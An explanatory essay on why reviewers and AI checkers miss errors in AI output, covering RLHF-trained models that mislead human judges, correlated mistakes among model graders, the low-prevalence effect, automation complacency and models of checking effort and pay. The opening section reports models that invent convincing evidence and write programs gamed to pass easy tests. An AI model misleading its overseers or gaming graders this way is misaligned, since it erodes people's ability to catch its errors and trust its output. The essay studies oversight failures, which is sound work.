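Training can create new plausible errors if it rewards a system for looking right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates the ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes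 to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

After training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but human judges accepted more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers to questions about stories that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For faulty programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the increase.

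The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on running tests, usually simple ones. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the judge's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

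Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward answers only for how correct they sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

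Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is an example of what training can do when the model can't work out the right answer and the grader can't recognise it, so the grader can only reward answers for sounding right. Their own comparison fits this explanation, because when they rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, but a developer who relies on poor graders for hard tasks could recreate its conditions.

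### People who expect the answer to be right

People can also make an error more plausible to themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI's answers were correct most of the time but not always. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time and the freelancers' were right 73% to 74%, so the freelancers would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

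That accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors they caught. Someone who accepts every answer catches no errors but scores 75%, the same as someone who catches half of the wrong answers and rejects a sixth of the right ones.

After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

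Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were right 73% of the time, and the best two outscored all 106 people who had seen the answers. The group is too small to show that people check better without seeing the answer first, but the idea would be easy to test.

Two possible remedies had mixed results. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written questions to guide their research, but the questions did not help, and experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. In a separate experiment with 192 people, half read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

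These experiments used models from 2023, and people may be even less attentive to a system that is wrong much less than a quarter of the time.

### Why a second AI checker may add little

If one checker misses too many errors, the obvious remedy is to add another. If two checkers each miss 12.5% of errors, independently of each other, only about 1.6% of errors (12.5% × 12.5%) get past both.

Now give them the 100 errors from the start of this section, where each checker misses 5% of the 90 obvious errors and 80% of the 10 plausible ones. Together they miss

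$$90 \times 0.05^2 + 10 \times 0.8^2 \approx 6.6,$$

or about four times as many. As with Littlewood's hard inputs, this happens even if the checkers have nothing else in common, because both find the same errors difficult. If the second checker is effectively a copy of the first, it misses everything the first one missed, and 12.5 errors still escape.

A measure called *error consistency* places real checkers on this scale. It compares how often two checkers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

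$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If both have a miss rate of $m$, the share of errors that both miss works out as

$$m^2 + k\,m(1-m).$$

In the three cases above, $k$ is 0, 0.46 and 1. Two checkers that are each 90% accurate will agree by chance at least 81% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated, so high agreement between good checkers is only weak evidence that they make the same mistakes.

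Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability the model assigns to it. They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though all the comparisons were between models from different developers.

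*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in a set of 71 models, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the link between accuracy and shared mistakes remained after allowing for this.

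Some of the shared mistakes may come from errors in the answer key, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Both studies also asked models to answer questions, not to check other models' work, and the models are now old. Still, shared mistakes clearly affect how models grade one another. A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' study, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

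Litvak's benchmark gives more direct evidence about checking. All 11 systems in its ranking missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500, so together they would most likely have caught all 100. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern of shared failures in separately written programs.

Adding checkers still helped, since the best system alone missed 29, but running the same model three times found nothing new. The 11 systems also produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to read them to find the real errors.

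A less accurate checker can be the better choice as a second checker. Suppose it catches 60% of obvious errors and 60% of plausible ones. Alone, it would miss 40 of the 100 errors, compared with 12.5 for the first checker. But if the checkers' misses are unrelated within each type, adding it to the first leaves 1.8 obvious errors and 3.2 plausible ones, for a total of 5. Two checkers like the first would leave 6.6.

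### Errors in automated alignment research

Some AI safety researchers worry about undetected errors in automated alignment research, in which AI agents would study whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even agents not trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. They give five reasons why such errors would be harder to spot than those in human research.

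One argument is that developers train AI agents to win human approval, so the agents' remaining errors will be the ones that reviewers tend to miss. The selection example supports this, but it also implies that fewer errors get past reviewers unless training creates new plausible ones. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how training might do that but doesn't measure how often it does. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, so AI agents differ from them in degree.

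Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a test file something like "scheming_test", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to check for this at first, but could easily add it to a checklist once somebody had noticed it. Strange mistakes can also be easier to see, as with the glue on the pizza. This reason is strongest if each new generation of agents makes new kinds of strange mistakes.

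There is better evidence that agents' errors will be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is, that chance is at least 5%. Human researchers share assumptions too, as 19th-century physicists did when they assumed that a substance called the ether carried light. But copies of one model have far more in common than members of a profession do.

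The fourth reason is that agents could produce many more studies than people have time to read closely. Reviewers would then have less time for each study and more errors to find, even though no single error would be harder to see.

Agents may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow. Experiments that use questions with known answers can't test this. A computer can verify a formal proof that nobody understands, but deciding whether a laboratory result predicts how a model will behave in the world takes judgement, and there is no similar procedure for checking that judgement.

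In most fields, later experiments expose many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. But if a study wrongly declares a dangerous model safe, people may discover the mistake only after the model is released. Researchers could test part of the argument before then by planting comparable errors in alignment studies written by people and by AI agents, and comparing how many of the errors reviewers find in each group.

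## What human reviewers miss when errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. A test with planted errors usually contains far more errors than reviewers' ordinary work, so it can overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The volunteers could study each image for as long as they liked, so time limits didn't cause the misses.

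### Radiologists and airport screeners

Professionals show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added the cases so gradually that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where the share with cancer was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

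In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. But people may also read more carefully when they know a researcher will score them, and the study can't rule this out. A cleaner version is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and researchers can't ask them to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

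The effect also appears in cytologists reading cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were common only in the fourth set. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again, according to *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* in Scientific American.

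### Seeing less, or answering "nothing there" more readily

Reviewers may miss more errors because they can no longer tell errors from correct work, or because they have become more inclined to answer "nothing there". *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that every case makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Cases with an error raise more suspicion on average than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags a case when their suspicion passes a certain level.

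Let $H$ be the detection rate and $F$ the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The first quantity, $d'$, is the *sensitivity*. It measures how far apart the two ranges are, and it falls if the reviewer can no longer see the difference. The second, $c$, is the *criterion*. It is zero when the reviewer draws the line halfway between the two averages, and it rises as the reviewer becomes readier to answer "nothing there". (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate instead.)

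The radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. The first two rows of the table give $d'$ and $c$ as calculated from these rates. The third row shows what would have happened if only the criterion had changed.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
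| Laboratory $d'$ with clinic criterion | 23% | 15% | 1.79 | 0.16 |

By this calculation, the change in criterion accounts for 11 percentage points of the 18-point increase in misses, and the fall in $d'$ accounts for the rest. But chance alone could explain the fall in $d'$ from 1.79 to 1.37, because the clinic's rates come from only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, and the standard error of its $d'$ is nearly 0.3. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant either.

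Becoming readier to answer "nothing there" is often sensible. If a share $p$ of cases contain an error, and a miss does $k$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the criterion that minimises total harm is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}.$$

Suppose $d'$ is 2 and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. When half the cases contain an error, the best criterion is 0. When 1% do, the best criterion is 2.3, and a reviewer who adopts it misses 90% of the errors. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% is still 0. In everyday life few rare things are dangerous, so a high criterion for them works well, but a reviewer who carries that habit into cancer screening will miss too many cancers.

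*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It supports the view that mainly the criterion changes when targets are rare. The criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.1. The change in $d'$ was 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

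The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish weak results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

The shift was also about one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, so people learn to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with road hazards and with blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets once clear ones became scarce.

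People who review AI output seldom find out immediately whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback probably overstate the effect on them. But the radiologists had at best partial feedback in the clinic, and they still missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Reviewers may also hear about their false alarms more often than their misses, because colleagues will complain about a needless correction but may never notice a missed error. That would shift the criterion in the same direction as rarity does.

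### Minds that wander

Boredom is another possible explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They got no feedback on their answers.

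People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and on displays that contained a target, minds wandered more often in the group that rarely saw one. In most of the analyses, a statistical model that included mind wandering predicted errors no better when target frequency was added. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too, because the competing models often performed almost equally well and two decades of research suggest a direct effect.

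Two findings weaken the mind-wandering explanation. On displays without a target, which made up 90% of what the low-prevalence group saw, that group's minds did not clearly wander more than the other group's, although boredom should show during long stretches without targets. Mind wandering also increased both false alarms and misses, so it should reduce $d'$, but the meta-analysis found no reliable change in $d'$. Mind wandering may matter more in tasks without feedback, where the shift in criterion is smaller.

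### Whether more errors escape in total

Because of the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but there are also fewer errors to miss. In 10,000 images like Wolfe's, if 50% contain a tool, volunteers would miss 7% of the 5,000 tools, or 350. If 1% contain a tool, they would miss 30% of the 100 tools, or 30. The number of tools falls fiftyfold while the miss rate rises about fourfold, so total misses fall by a factor of almost 12.

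If the miss rate had stayed at 7%, volunteers would have missed only 7 tools. Misses would then have fallen by 343 instead of 320, so the higher miss rate cancelled only about 7% of the reduction. Making targets fifty times rarer could have increased the number of misses only if volunteers had originally missed fewer than 2% of targets.

The less an error's frequency falls, the more easily a higher miss rate can raise the total number missed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those rates, over 10,000 searches, players would miss an item 8 times if it appeared in 1% of them and about 11 times if it appeared in 0.15%.

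This is close to break-even, and an item that appeared in 0.1% of searches would escape only about 7 times. The rare items were also different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to see. Still, the example fits the earlier rule that a reversal happens only when checkers previously missed very little. Players also adjusted to how often each particular item appeared. A reviewer of AI output who sees errors fairly often could therefore still be bad at spotting any one kind if there are many kinds.

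The experiments don't show how large the effect is for that reviewer. Their participants looked for a known object in a picture, while someone checking an AI-written summary has to understand it, compare it with a source and recognise a mistake that nobody described in advance. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, though an AI system's error rate may well be that low.

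Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if each error is no harder to see. They miss a still larger share when the errors also become more plausible. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers miss 5% of them, or 5 errors. A new version makes 10 errors in the same number of outputs. If rarity alone doubles the miss rate to 10%, reviewers miss 1 error. If the remaining errors are also so plausible that the miss rate rises to 60%, reviewers miss 6, which is more than before.

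### People who monitor automation

Reviewers of AI output usually start from the machine's answer instead of forming their own, an arrangement researchers were studying long before chatbots. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too rarely and missing its failures as a result. It became a concern in aviation because some pilots relied too heavily on cockpit automation.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who monitored automation alongside other tasks were most complacent when it was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, the automation's reliability made no difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises this and later work, including an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then fewer than people who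 did the job by hand.

In eye-tracking studies, people who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen, and moving that part to the centre did not solve the problem. They seem to focus on the work that only they can do, which may be reasonable when the machine seldom fails. Reviewers may also rationally decide to check less.

A more recent experiment found only a partial effect of reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser recommended one and was right on either 65% or 90% of missions. Overall, people rejected wrong recommendations about equally well with either adviser. However, those who saw the most detailed account of the adviser's calculations rejected 76%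 of wrong recommendations with the less reliable adviser and 65% with the more reliable one.

The researchers had hoped that more detail would protect people against complacency, but it didn't. It is unclear whether the detail caused the drop, because the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. Participants also handled one mission at a time, so the weak overall effect is consistent with what Parasuraman and colleagues found for people with a single task. Even if people caught 65% of wrong recommendations instead of 76%, they would not necessarily accept more of them in total. If wrong recommendations fell in proportion to the adviser's unreliability, from 35 to 10 in every 100 missions, people would accept about 8 from the worse adviser and 3 or 4 from the better one.

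A study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua appears to show that better AI can make people's decisions worse. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the candidates' mathematical ability. Some recruiters had no AI, some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some had one that was right 85% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, which Dell'Acqua described as "falling asleep at the wheel".

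The differences in accuracy were small. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins reads the results as showing that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. On a measure that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the gap between the two AI groups was barely statistically significant.

Collins doubts that the difference would appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The recruiters also read that one system had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some", so the wording could have changed their behaviour as much as the AI's accuracy did.

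Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. They lost more than ten percentage points by overruling it, mostly when it was right. Closer attention might not have helped, since people working alone did worse than either AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who can recognise an error by looking carefully, and its AI systems were wrong far too often for their errors to count as rare.

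### Remedies and their costs

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before answering, showing them half of the display at a time, and using eye tracking to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, suggest choosing better searchers instead. Among 141 students, five measures, including memory for visual details and performance on a short search with frequent targets, together explained more than half of the differences in how well people found rare targets. An employer could use such tests, but they don't show who is good at checking text.

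Showing reviewers bursts of frequent targets reduces misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a luggage-screening experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues showed people 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. They inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and people received feedback. People then missed targets no more often when targets were rare than when they were frequent, but false alarms rose and $d'$ stayed about the same. In later studies with cytologists and airport screeners, bursts also improved $d'$. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to be repeated. In the luggage experiment, they required 40% more images.

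When errors are rare, human reviewers, like automated graders, can raise many extra false alarms for each additional error they catch. Suppose a remedy brought radiologists' detection and false-alarm rates in the clinic to their laboratory levels. In 10,000 cases with 100 cancers, they would find 18 more cancers and raise about 690 more false alarms, or about 38 for each extra cancer. Before pushing reviewers to flag more, an organisation should therefore decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

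False feedback can also reduce misses while raising false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. At intervals, they told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that its members were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but it raised more false alarms, and $d'$ did not change significantly. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no detectable effect. When the researchers tried to reduce both kinds of mistake by giving false feedback about both, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. An employer using false feedback would also have to keep deceiving its staff. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses without deception.

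*Probe trials* are cases with a known target, scattered through ordinary work. Reviewers learn the answer after each one. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 probes increased the share of real targets they found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A single burst of 50 extra displays worked about as well. Students also spent about 8% longer on empty displays with either kind of extra trial.

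When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the probes. Eye tracking indicated that the probes drew their attention to shapes like the more frequent letter, but did not make them inspect more items. If this carries over to AI output, planting wrong numbers would make reviewers better at finding wrong numbers, but might do little to help them find omissions or errors nobody has thought of.

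Probes also take time that reviewers could spend on a second reading. Chen and Howe compared the two uses in a laboratory version of Australian breast screening. Under double reading, two people each examined every image, and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person examined each image and used the time saved on *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the extra images, because real radiologists would have to know.

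With letters as targets, catch trials probably increased both detections and false alarms, and the evidence for a better $d'$ was weak. With blurred discs that looked more like tumours, detections and false alarms both rose again, and $d'$ was about the same under the two schemes. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. Only seven pairs of first readers took part, so the study could have been too small to detect a modest advantage for either scheme. The workload was also not quite equal in the letter experiment. Each person examined the same number of images, but took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare one empty with catch trials and 13.5 seconds under double reading.

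The benefit of a second reading depends on why the first reader missed the target. Studies disagree about whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect, and *Errors in visual search* offers a possible reason. People miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but they tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. A second reader, like a second AI checker, should therefore catch many of the obvious errors that a bored reviewer overlooked, but fewer of the plausible ones.

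## Why checking effort falls as the error rate falls

Reviewers miss rare errors partly because their attention lapses. But even a fully attentive reviewer has a reason to check less as a system improves, because checking takes time and prevents less harm when errors are rarer. Suppose a full check takes 10 minutes and catches every error, and an error that escapes takes 600 minutes to deal with later. If 10% of outputs contain an error, a check saves 60 minutes on average. If only 1% do, it saves an average of 6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes the check takes.

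### How long a careful reviewer should check

Lijo models a reviewer who decides how many minutes to spend on each AI draft. A draft contains an error with probability $p$. If it does, a reviewer who looks for $V$ minutes finds the error with probability

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find. The formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the target is. Repairing an error that the reviewer finds takes $R$ minutes, and an escaped error costs $c$ minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

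After $V$ minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is $p\,e^{-V/\kappa}$. In the next minute the reviewer finds a remaining error with probability of about $1/\kappa$, which saves $c-R$ minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

$$p\,e^{-V/\kappa} > \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

The left-hand side is also the share of drafts that would go out with an error if the reviewer stopped now. The reviewer keeps checking until that share falls to the threshold on the right, however high the error rate was at the start. If the error rate is already below the threshold, the reviewer doesn't check at all.

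In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and an escaped error uses up 600 minutes. The threshold is $5/590$, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate | Checking time per draft | Share of errors missed | Drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 28% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
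| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 100% | 0.1% |

Above the threshold, the miss rate rises exactly as fast as the error rate falls. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the reviewer spends about 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the same number of errors escape. The detection rate falls from 97% in the first row to 15% in the fourth, although the reviewer makes the best choice in every row. Fewer errors escape only when the error rate drops below the threshold or when checking gets easier. If each figure linked to its source and errors took half as long to find, the threshold would be about half as high.

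The constant escape rate depends on details of the model, such as its assumption that the reviewer reads for the planned time even after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly more drafts go out wrong as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the error rate is 30% to 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. This happens because the reviewer gives up on a draft when the chance that it still contains an error falls to 0.85%. With a worse AI, the reviewer finds and repairs errors in more of the drafts before reaching that point, so fewer go out with that remaining risk. Lijo also tried other formulas for how quickly people find errors, and the escape rate wasn't constant with those either. Nobody has yet tested whether real reviewers let errors through at a constant rate.

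### Overestimating the AI

All this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. By the rule of three, a reviewer would need 352 fully checked drafts with no errors to show that the rate is below 0.85%, and few people keep such records.

Suppose a reviewer believes that errors are $m$ times rarer than they are. The reviewer stops checking when the believed escape rate reaches the threshold, so the true escape rate is $m$ times the threshold. If the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors lose about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes.

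In this model, people let more errors through with a more reliable AI only if their trust in it rises faster than its reliability. Suppose reviewers know that the old system makes errors in 10% of drafts, and 0.85% of drafts go out with errors. A new system makes errors in 5%, but reviewers believe the rate is 0.5% because of its reputation, so they stop checking. Now 5% of drafts go out with errors, nearly six times as many as before. If reviewers had known the true rate, the share would have stayed at 0.85%. If the new system's error rate had been below 0.85%, fewer drafts would have gone out with errors than before, whatever reviewers believed.

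Lijo tested how false beliefs affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and some briefs had one planted wrong figure. It could look up any line of a company's accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so spending 27 minutes to check all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

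In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about 7 fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In each of those briefs, the reviewer had not looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Warning the reviewer that the 3% rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

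The reviewer correctly did the calculation in its instructions, but with a false number. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to a reliable system. It used one model, planted errors and explicit costs, with no human reviewers.

The reviewer also departed from the model's prediction that checking falls gradually. When it knew the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or all nine figures in 96% of briefs. In this task, nine lookups are certain to find any error, while Koopman's formula always leaves some chance of missing one. Because of this difference, a lower error rate can let more errors through even when the reviewer knows the true rate. At an error rate of 5%, an all-or-nothing reviewer with these costs checks everything and no errors escape. At 4%, checking costs more than the errors it would prevent, so the reviewer checks nothing and 4%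 of briefs go out wrong. This fits the earlier finding that a better system lets more errors through only where checkers used to miss very few.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who can use the time saved on checking to take on more projects. The worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends as long as seems worthwhile reviewing and correcting the result. The worker aims to complete as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours. Qi and Wang prove that if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, the number of successes never falls as the AI improves. If the worker overestimates that ability by enough, successes fall over part of the range of AI ability and can drop below what the worker would achieve without AI. Underestimating it only slows the gains.

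The table applies their formulas to a worker with 100 hours, when each project takes one hour to set up. On its own, the AI succeeds in 21% of projects.

| | Review per project | Projects attempted | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| With AI, worker knows it succeeds 21% of the time | 0.80 hours | 56 | 36 | 20 |
| With AI, worker believes it succeeds 50% of the time | none | 100 | 21 | 79 |

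In the second row, the share of projects that fail rises from 32% to 36% even though the worker has judged the AI correctly. When a project fails, this worker loses only the time already spent, so the best strategy is to attempt more projects and review each one less. That may be reasonable for someone drafting sales pitches, but not for someone writing prescriptions. Lijo's reviewer avoids this because the model includes the harm done by an escaped error.

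Qi and Wang suggest that employers correct overestimates through training and by publishing failure rates. In their model, this always helps the employer. Correcting mild scepticism, however, can reduce profit because sceptical workers take more care over each project. They have not tested the model on real workers.

### Paying people to check

Lijo's reviewer takes into account all the harm a missed error does. Employees usually don't bear that harm themselves, so an employer has to give them a reason to look for errors. Giving them that reason gets more expensive as the AI improves, which Bastani and Cachon call the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

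The simplest scheme pays a bonus $B$ for each correct output. Suppose the AI errs with probability $p$, and a reviewer who makes effort $e$, between 0 and 1, catches a share $e$ of its errors. In the example that Yin and colleagues use, this effort costs the reviewer $e^2/2$, here in dollars. The output is correct with probability $1-p(1-e)$, so the reviewer expects to gain

$$B\,[1-p(1-e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}.$$

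This is highest when $e = Bp$. An employer who wants a given level of effort must therefore pay

$$B = \frac{e}{p}.$$

Getting a reviewer to catch 80% of errors requires a bonus of \$8 per correct output when the AI errs in 10% of outputs, \$80 when it errs in 1%, and \$800 when it errs in 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents per output. The bonus has to be so large because nearly every output is already correct, so a reviewer who does nothing still collects almost all of it. Yin and colleagues prove that any scheme in which pay rises in proportion to accuracy has this problem, including one that rewards accuracy on a random sample of outputs. The expected payment must grow at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the error rate.

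*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the pay workers can command.

An employer may respond by stopping review. Suppose each missed error costs \$1,000, and the employer can either pay to have 80% of errors caught or release every output unchecked. The table shows the average cost per output.

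| | Bonus | Harm from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 4%, with review | \$19.84 | \$8 | \$27.84 |
| AI errs in 4%, no review | none | \$40 | \$40 |
| AI errs in 3%, with review | \$26.51 | \$6 | \$32.51 |
| AI errs in 3%, no review | none | \$30 | \$30 |

The employer does best to pay for review of the 4% system's outputs, and 0.8% of them go out wrong. Review isn't worth paying for with the 3% system, so the full 3% go out wrong. The better AI therefore lets through nearly four times as many errors and costs the employer more overall. Reviewing its outputs would have prevented \$24 of harm per output at a cost to the reviewer of 32 cents.

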